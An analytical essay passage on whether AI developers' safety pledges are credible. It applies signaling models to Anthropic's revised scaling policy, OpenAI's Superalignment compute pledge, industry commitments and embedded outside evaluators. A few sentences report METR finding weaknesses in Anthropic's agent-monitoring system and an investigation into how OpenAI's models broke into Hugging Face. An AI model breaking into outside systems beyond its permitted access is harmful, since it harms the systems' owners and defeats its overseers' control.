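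Patell and Guest discuss refundable deposits by the American government and find three difficulties. First, if the government gets its money back on a fixed date, it can behave until then and break its word the next day. They suggest that it could instead keep a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Second, the right amount is hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with far more powerful AI. Third, that country might take the deposit back by force. A company would have more trouble using force, but it could spend years in court over whether it had met the terms.

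Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect without a new decision to punish. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant could notify the UN Security Council of serious violations. Sanctions would then return automatically after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

Reducible costs include preparations that make it cheaper to keep a promise. CSET's example is investing in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to inspect. A developer that has already paid for this can test its next model for less, so it has less reason to skip the tests. But interpretable models may also be better products, in which case a careless developer would make the same investment.

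### When a penalty makes everyone behave

Patell and Guest's model gives different results for promises than for sunk costs. As before, each side loses 60 in a war, and an aggressive State A gains 140 by exploiting its advantage over State B. Now A promises restraint and loses m if it breaks the promise.

If m is at least 140, an aggressive state has nothing to gain by breaking its promise. Both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so B has no reason to attack. This is a pooling equilibrium, so B learns nothing about A's intentions. A refundable deposit of 140 has the same effect.

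The promise does not reveal whether a state is aggressive, because an aggressive state would always make it. Without a promise, an aggressive state would suffer a war and lose 60. With one, it avoids the war and gets either zero by keeping its word or 140 − m by breaking it, so it can always get at least zero. Instalment costs are even less useful. State A incurs them whether or not it exploits its advantage, so they neither restrain an aggressive state nor identify it. Sunk costs fail for the same reason.

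There is an exception for promises and deposits if an aggressive state also loses an amount r by leaving its advantage unused. If r is at least 60, it would rather fight immediately than promise and hold back. If the penalty m is at least 200, it would also rather fight than promise and cheat, since cheating would leave it with 140 − 200 = −60. Both conditions must hold for only a restrained state to make the promise, so even a very large penalty is not enough on its own.

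Promises to a regulator work in a similar way. In the earlier example, each week of testing cost the careful developer a net $4 million and the careless one $10 million. Suppose the regulator extends trust worth $60 million to any developer that promises to test a dangerous model for a set number of weeks. A developer that breaks its promise incurs a penalty, which includes the value of any trust it loses.

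| Promised testing | Penalty ($ million) | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 10 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 5 weeks | 30 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 5 weeks | 80 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises and keeps its word |
| 10 weeks | 80 | Promises and keeps its word | Makes no promise |

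Only the ten-week promise reveals a developer's type at the time of the promise. The careless developer wouldn't make it, because keeping it would cost $100 million and breaking it $80 million, both more than the regulator's trust is worth. With a five-week promise and a $30 million penalty, the regulator learns which developer is careless only when that developer breaks the promise, which may be too late.

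With five weeks and a penalty of 80, the regulator gets all the testing it asked for but learns nothing about either developer. That could be enough if it cares about only one model. But it has seen only how a developer behaves under threat of a penalty, which is a problem when the developer faces a decision that the promise doesn't cover. The weakest penalty shows that even a careful developer will break a promise if keeping it costs enough and the penalty is small.

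### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was the first company with such a framework and that eleven others have since adopted similar ones. The policy set stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. The original text, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it developed models faster than it could comply with the safeguards for their level.

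Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The October 2024 version made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

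Anthropic dropped the promise in its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally." The recommendations now include protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment.

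Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It also kept its existing safeguards and added a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic calls its new list of safety goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

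Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

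Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. This uncertainty weakened its case that others should act. The American government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

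Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company might then have to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause. Any promise has this weakness when the company that made it also decides whether its conditions have been met.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that they did not depend on ironclad commitments, because a company would find it embarrassing to fall short and would therefore work harder on its safeguards.

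Some critics remembered stronger assurances. Oliver Habryka said in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. He thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Another objection was that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the policy had been clear about when the company would pause, and that whether it might revise those conditions was a separate question. Karnofsky said he was somewhat surprised that people had offered so few specifics about who promised what and who had relied on it.

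Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold first. Mowshowitz argues that its new position goes well beyond that exception, since Anthropic is now willing to get there first itself. Williams and Freund worry that the company has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise it wouldn't keep.

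A measurable penalty is hard to find. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic, but don't estimate how many or what it cost the company. The organizers of a statement against Anthropic in November 2026 cited the revision among their complaints. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was large, so any commercial penalty was evidently bearable, though the figure doesn't show what the company would have earned if it had kept the promise. According to Mowshowitz, a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause stood near zero by April. The market measured what traders expected of Anthropic rather than any penalty it suffered, and after the revision there was little left to force a pause.

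Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust that elects most of the board's members. Anthropic had issued three further versions by May 26. A company that can amend a promise before its conditions apply never has to break it, so an audience that wants to hold the company to its promise has to penalize it for amending the promise.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

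In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This was OpenAI's best-known safety pledge, and including a specific figure should have made it easier to check.

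OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was less definite than it looked. It was a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if capacity later grew fivefold, the pledge would amount to only 4 percent of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so the team could have received almost nothing in the first year and still have got the full amount by the fourth.

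Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never given it close to 20 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI published no accounts from which outsiders could calculate the shortfall.

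Secrecy weakens the penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose a broken promise would cost a developer $80 million in lost trust if discovered, but outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of finding out. The expected penalty is then $20 million, and the careless developer that kept its promise to test for five weeks would now break it. In OpenAI's case, the public learned of the shortfall largely because senior people left and others talked to a reporter.

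Anthropic announced its revision, explained it and faced criticism immediately. If audiences punish developers more harshly for openly revising a pledge than for quietly neglecting it, developers have a reason to choose neglect. Mowshowitz seems to have this in mind when he thanks Anthropic for its candor while insisting that it should still face consequences.

### What a broken pledge teaches

A developer that breaks a pledge may have been careless all along, may have been careful when it made the pledge and become less so, or may be just as careful as before but face different circumstances.

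When a developer drops a promise, how much an observer should lower its opinion of that developer depends on how likely a careful developer would have been to do the same. Suppose the observer at first thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careless one would drop the promise 90 percent of the time. If a careful one would drop it only 10 percent of the time, a dropped promise cuts the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 10 percent. If the industry has changed so much that 60 percent of careful developers would drop it too, the chance falls only to 40 percent.

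Much of the argument about Anthropic concerns this second percentage. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of the revision. He told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to shift into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). That would be a change in circumstances, but Anthropic had anticipated competition and written an exception for it in 2024. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI, and that it later abandoned this position too. A second reversal in the same direction makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

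Changed circumstances are a weaker excuse for OpenAI. Its pledge covered a fixed share of the computing power it had secured by 2023, and its total supply grew afterwards. Demand for its products also grew, so giving the promised computing power to safety research would have cost it more in lost business. But a careful developer should have expected that when it made the pledge.

A developer's type can also change. Its leaders may leave, or they may want different things once the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Karnofsky, for instance, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Patell and Guest show how this possibility undermines even a promise that everyone believes. Let p be the chance that a restrained State A turns aggressive after making its promise, and let V_B be State B's loss if A exploits its advantage. B expects to lose p × V_B if it waits and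 loses c if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With c = 60 and V_B = 300, B attacks if it thinks the chance of a change is above 20 percent, even if it has no doubt about A's present intentions.

Anthropic's later behavior may help distinguish these explanations. If it dropped its promise only because of its rivals, it should be willing to delay, as its new policy provides, when they fall far behind or adopt strong safeguards. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

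### Good behavior before the stakes rise

Keeping promises for years may not prove much either. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each of its markets. Starting a price war costs the store more than it gains in that market. If everyone knows this, the store won't fight the last competitor, because there is nobody left to deter. It then has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store likes fighting, an ordinary store will fight early on to keep them thinking so.

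For a developer, keeping a costly safety promise plays the same role as fighting. Suppose a developer will release five models, and an audience decides before each release whether to trust it. The audience trusts the developer only if it thinks the developer is at least 50 percent likely to keep its promise on that model. Being trusted is worth $60 million to the developer each time. A careless developer can gain another $20 million by breaking its promise, but nobody will trust it again. A careful developer always keeps its promise, and the audience initially thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that this developer is careful.

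In equilibrium, a careless developer always keeps its promise on the first model, so the audience learns nothing from seeing it kept. If the audience still trusts the developer, the probability that it keeps its promise is 78 percent on the second model, 43 percent on the third and 33 percent on the fourth. It always breaks its promise on the fifth. The audience's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful rises to 12.5 percent after the second kept promise, 25 percent after the third and 50 percent after the fourth. From the third model on, the audience is undecided about whether to trust the developer and does so only a quarter of the time, which is just enough to leave a careless developer undecided about whether to keep its promise.

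A longer series of models gives a careless developer more reason to behave well early on. With a single model, the audience would trust the developer only if it saw at least a 50 percent chance that the developer was careful. Each additional model halves this threshold, to about 3 percent with five models and 0.1 percent with ten. A good early record is therefore weakest as evidence when the developer has the most future business to protect.

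The series can end before a developer's last model. With five more models to come, future trust is worth at most $300 million to a careless developer, plus $20 million for cheating on the final one. If breaking its promise on the current model would earn it $500 million, it will break the promise whatever its reputation. An audience that sees such a model coming should treat it as the last in the series and expect good behavior to become less reliable as that model approaches.

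Anthropic implemented its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says it could do so at reasonable cost. It then revised its policy before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet alone. A careless developer in Kreps and Wilson's model would behave much the same way, but so might a careful developer that had concluded pausing alone was useless. Either kind could have afforded the 2025 safeguards, so implementing them doesn't show which kind Anthropic is.

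## Why developers can settle on the same cheap gestures

Careful developers sometimes have little reason to set themselves apart, even when they could. In the earlier example, a week of delay costs careful developers $4 million and careless ones $10 million, and full trust is worth $60 million to either type. Careful developers must delay for 6 weeks to prove themselves, which leaves them with $36 million of that $60 million. Now suppose the regulator believes, correctly, that 70 percent of developers are careful.

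If nobody delays, every developer gets the same treatment, worth 0.7 × 60 = $42 million, so a careful developer does better by not delaying, even though the regulator then can't distinguish it from careless ones. Careless developers gain even more from being treated the same, because they would get nothing if the regulator could identify them.

This is a pooling equilibrium as long as the regulator draws no conclusion from a delay, perhaps because it attributes any delay to slow engineering. Since nobody delays, the regulator never sees evidence that it is wrong.

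### Whether one developer can break away

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, which earlier picked out the shortest separating delay, can also show whether pooling will last. If the most favorable audience reaction to an unexpected action would make only the careful type better off than it is under pooling, the audience should conclude that a developer who takes that action is careful. The pooling equilibrium fails the test if a careful developer, expecting that conclusion, would rather take the action.

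Here the unexpected action is a delay of d weeks, and each developer currently has 42. With the regulator's full trust, a careful developer would end up with 60 − 4d and a careless one with 60 − 10d. The careful developer gains if

60 − 4d > 42, or d < 4.5,

and the careless one gains if

60 − 10d > 42, or d < 1.8.

A delay of between 1.8 and 4.5 weeks is therefore worthwhile only for a careful developer. After waiting 2 weeks, for example, a careful developer would have $52 million, while a careless one would have $40 million, less than it would get by releasing at once. The regulator should conclude that any developer that waits 2 weeks is careful, and pooling breaks down.

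The result changes if trust is worth $200 million to the careless developer. Average treatment is then worth $140 million to it, and it gains from a delay of d weeks if 200 − 10d > 140, which holds for any delay under 6 weeks. The careful developer still won't wait longer than 4.5 weeks, so the careless developer would gain by imitating any delay the careful one would choose. The regulator therefore has no grounds for trusting a developer that waits, and pooling remains possible.

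The share of careful developers, p, does not affect which of these results holds. A careful developer gains from any delay shorter than (1 − p)B_C/k_C, and a careless one from any delay shorter than (1 − p)B_R/k_R. Because both limits contain the factor 1 − p, pooling without delay fails the test exactly when some delay could separate the two types. A higher p only shortens the delay needed to break the pattern. If 99 percent of developers were careful, a delay of between 10 and 25 hours would be enough.

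The careful developers may regret breaking away, though. Once all of them wait 2 weeks, a developer that releases at once looks careless and gets nothing, so the careless ones wait 2 weeks too. The regulator goes back to giving every developer the average treatment, and the careful developers now have 42 − 8 = $34 million. They wait longer to set themselves apart, and the careless ones copy them for as long as this is profitable. The delays stop growing at 6 weeks, when the careful developers have $36 million instead of the $42 million they started with. If they foresaw this, they might all prefer to release on time, which is one reason to doubt that the intuitive criterion predicts what real companies do.

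### Other reasons the types stay together

Many gestures cost careful and careless developers about the same. Suppose a safety policy costs any developer $2 million to write, and the regulator assumes that a company without one is careless. Both types then publish a policy, each keeps $40 million, and the regulator learns nothing about which developers are careful. Asking for a longer document doesn't help, because the extra pages also cost both types the same.

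A ceiling on delay can have a similar effect. If investors or a shortage of cash prevent any developer from waiting more than 4 weeks, none can wait the 6 weeks needed to separate careful developers from careless ones. If the regulator distrusts anyone who releases sooner than 4 weeks, a careless developer will pay $40 million to wait that long for average treatment worth $42 million. With a ceiling of 5 weeks, waiting would cost a careless developer $50 million, and slightly fewer than half of careless developers would copy the careful ones. The regulator could then raise its estimate of the chance that a developer that waited is careful, but only from 70 to 83 percent.

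Imitating a careful developer costs less when outsiders can't observe developers well. A careless developer whose model needs 6 more weeks of ordinary engineering can call that time a safety delay at no cost. Even if the regulator sees through such claims one time in four and then withdraws all trust, the claim is still worth up to $45 million on average. An audience that rewards announcements immediately and never checks later gives careful and careless developers alike a reason to announce restraint but none to follow through.

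### Developers that skip the gesture

A company that omits a common gesture may still be careful. *Too Cool for School?* (2002), by the economists Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To, examines signaling to audiences that have some other, imperfect information about the sender, such as a reference. Senders of middling quality may then signal to set themselves apart from the worst, while the best senders, who expect their references to distinguish them from the worst, set themselves apart from the middling ones by not signaling. The economists called this countersignaling, and the participants in their laboratory experiment learned to do it.

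In the earlier example, the middling developer kept $12 million after waiting 3 weeks, and the careful one, which had to wait 8 weeks to distinguish itself, kept only $28 million. Now suppose the regulator also talks to former employees, who always speak well of a careful developer, one time in ten of a middling one, and never of a careless one. If a developer does not wait but its former employees speak well of it, the regulator can conclude that it is careful. The careful developer releases at once and keeps the full $60 million. The middling one would get only $6 million on average by doing the same, so it still waits.

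The arrangement is fragile. If former employees spoke well of the middling developer one time in four, that developer would expect $15 million from releasing at once, compared with $12 million from waiting. It would then release at once, and the careful developer would no longer stand out.

The AI companies with the best reputations for safety have mostly made the common gestures. Outsiders also have few independent reports that could protect a silent company from suspicion. But published rankings would be a poor way to find countersignaling, because most award points for public documents, so a trusted company that published nothing would rank near the bottom.

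### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

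The average score was 53 percent, but scores varied widely: OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73 and Apple 13. All 16 companies had signed, so an observer could not have used signing to tell high scorers from low ones. The study can't show whether signing changed any company's conduct, because it has no comparison group of companies that refused and doesn't measure what the signatories did beforehand.

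Early signers scored higher, but this may have more to do with being large frontier developers than with signing early. The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the early signers' business practices. Six of the seven early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six average 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the later group's average.

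Some of the points took little effort to earn. Every company got one for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. A careless developer would find it harder to copy such an agreement than to join a consortium.

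The scores also measure what companies publish more than what they do. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some may have had good security without disclosing it. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research despite the reported shortfall in its Superalignment team's computing power. The researchers used only what the companies had released, so press reports could not lower its score.

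Brundage had already judged that the commitments lacked credibility, citing public distrust of AI and policymakers' interest in stronger measures. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months.

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

The pledges companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were more demanding on paper. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. They also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese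 signatories.

Signing was easy, but publishing a framework apparently took enough effort or exposed a company to enough scrutiny that some did not. Rosenstock points out that what a message conveys depends partly on the messages the sender could have sent and didn't. Suppose that careful signatories publish a framework 90 percent of the time and careless ones half the time. An observer who starts out 70 percent confident that a company is careful should become 81 percent confident if it publishes and 32 percent confident if it doesn't. A gesture that nearly everyone makes can be weak evidence that a company is careful, though failing to make it may still be strong evidence that the company is not.

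*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies had settled for much less than their competitors had shown to be possible.

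Vague wording accounts for much of this. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them relax their standards together. Promises this loose are hard to break, so a company earns little credit for keeping them.

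Even a fuller framework is weak evidence of later conduct. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written and did not check whether they followed it. Anthropic's framework scored highest in December 2025, two months before the company dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. All four had signed in Seoul, counting Google's signature as DeepMind's.

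Signing has a mixed record as a predictor of the institute's wider grades. In July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest of the nine companies graded. But xAI and Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, failed along with DeepSeek, which had not. The grades may also miss important changes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 out of 4.3 in December 2025, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put its score at 2.66 the following summer. The score barely changed despite Anthropic's withdrawal of its best-known promise, though improvements elsewhere may have offset the withdrawal.

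### Safety reports and what checking adds

Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Its February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, reassured it.

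A careless developer could have published the same conclusion with the same survey, and most readers would not have noticed the weakness. The review is more informative because Anthropic did not control its conclusions.

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, but "roughly two" would have given readers a more accurate impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought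 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### When silence counts against a developer

Checking companies' claims can also put pressure on companies that say nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet.

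Suppose a regulator would give five developers treatment worth $90, $70, $50, $30 and $10 million if it could see their safety records. Each developer can show its record at no cost, and the regulator can confirm that the record is genuine. If all five stay silent, each gets the average, $50 million.

1. The developers with records worth 90 and 70 do better by disclosing them, so they do.
2. The average of the other three is now only 30, so the developer worth 50 discloses too.
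3. Silence is then worth 20, and the developer worth 30 discloses.
4. Only the developer worth 10 is still silent, and the regulator knows exactly what its silence means.

No developer needed to burn money or delay a model, but the argument depends on the regulator being able to catch a false claim. Cheap talk could not achieve the same result, because the developer worth 10 would claim to be worth 90.

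It also depends on disclosure being cheap. If showing its record costs each developer $25 million in staff time and legal risk, the two best still disclose, but the other three can all stay silent and receive the average of $30 million. The developer worth $50 million would keep only $25 million if it disclosed, so its silence is reasonable. That silence also makes the developer worth $10 million harder to identify.

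Secrets can do more damage, because they may keep the most careful developer silent. Suppose disclosure is free for every developer except the one worth $90 million, whose safety evidence would also show competitors how to train a better model and so cost it $85 million. That developer stays silent, while those worth $70 million and $50 million disclose. The developers worth $30 million and $10 million now prefer to stay silent too, because each silent developer is valued at the average of the three, about $43 million. The worst developer is therefore valued at more than four times what it is worth.

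Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an explanation is true, and a careless developer could just as easily give it.

Silence can also mean that a developer has nothing to disclose. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that buyers know the seller has the information. A developer that never looked for a danger can truthfully say it has no evidence of one. If audiences accept that answer, developers have a reason not to look. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored close to zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks.

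Brundage proposes, as one remedy, a neutral auditor who could confirm that a claim is true without publishing all the evidence behind it. In the example, the developer worth 90 could then show the auditor its record without making its training methods public. After that, the others could no longer be mistaken for it by staying silent.

### What makes an outside evaluator informative

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, before release, through the kind of interface customers use. Such tests reveal little about how a company monitors its models or responds to warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing evaluators inside the company and giving them the kind of access to systems, documents and staff that employees doing comparable work have. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power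 and meat production.

Hosting evaluators can help distinguish cautious developers from careless ones because a careless developer has more for evaluators to find. Both types give up similar amounts of staff time and face a similar risk of leaked secrets. But Charnock and colleagues note that companies may also fear the discovery of improprieties that could damage their reputation or lead to legal trouble. A developer that has cut corners should fear this more.

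Suppose hosting evaluators costs any developer $5 million and earns it trust worth $60 million. If the evaluators publicly expose a careless developer, it loses that trust and another $40 million in business. With a probability q of exposure, it can expect

60(1 − q) − 40q − 5 = 55 − 100q.

A careless developer refuses to host evaluators if q, the probability that they publicly expose its bad practices, is above 55 percent. If q is 80 percent, hosting them would cost it $25 million on average, so only careful developers would let them in. If the developer can limit access or remove material from the report so that half of these discoveries never reach the public, q falls to 40 percent. The careless developer then gains $15 million on average by inviting evaluators, so both types invite them and hosting no longer shows which developers are careful.

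### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

The earliest arrangements were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

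In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, whatever its competitors did. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, so the promise alone stopped distinguishing Anthropic almost at once. Amodei would probably count that as a success, since the "race to the top" he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) means getting other companies to copy good practices. But each practice that spreads this way becomes less useful for telling companies apart, unless they carry it out differently.

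They have carried this one out in different ways. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that the team had six members. In November, OpenAI named four organizations for its own program: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms. The redaction terms in the METR column come from the assessment METR published in November.

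| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can remove or block | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
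| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether the company removed anything and whether its findings depended on it | How removals and other limits affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce takes no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research faces a further restriction. According to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines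 to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

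Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. The research may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about the company.

The wider access Anthropic gives evaluators has not given the public much more to examine. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, particularly for a study of how fast its research is advancing. However, the removals leave readers dependent on METR's judgment, which METR described as uncertain because much of the hidden evidence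 had several plausible interpretations.

METR's right to disclose removals is still valuable, because a company that could secretly remove material from a report would face no suspicion. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing and can at least ask why. But readers still can't tell whether a developer is protecting valuable secrets or hiding embarrassing findings, unless they trust the evaluator to object when a company removes something merely because it is unfavorable.

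Some unwelcome findings have reached the public. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in the spring and in November questioned how the company interpreted its own warning threshold. OpenAI let evaluators investigate one of its most embarrassing incidents, though with limited access. Neither company fully controls its evaluators' conclusions, but both decide what the evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting the companies' powers. Evaluators would get any information they requested unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse, and they would publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

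OpenAI's program has already produced a public dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reports that Apollo Research thinks it would need broader access for its findings to be credible. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research there, OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo speak openly about such limits, which a developer intent only on appearances would have had good reason to refuse. But the limits make Apollo less likely to find anything OpenAI would rather hide.

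## What the delays and pauses of AI developers show

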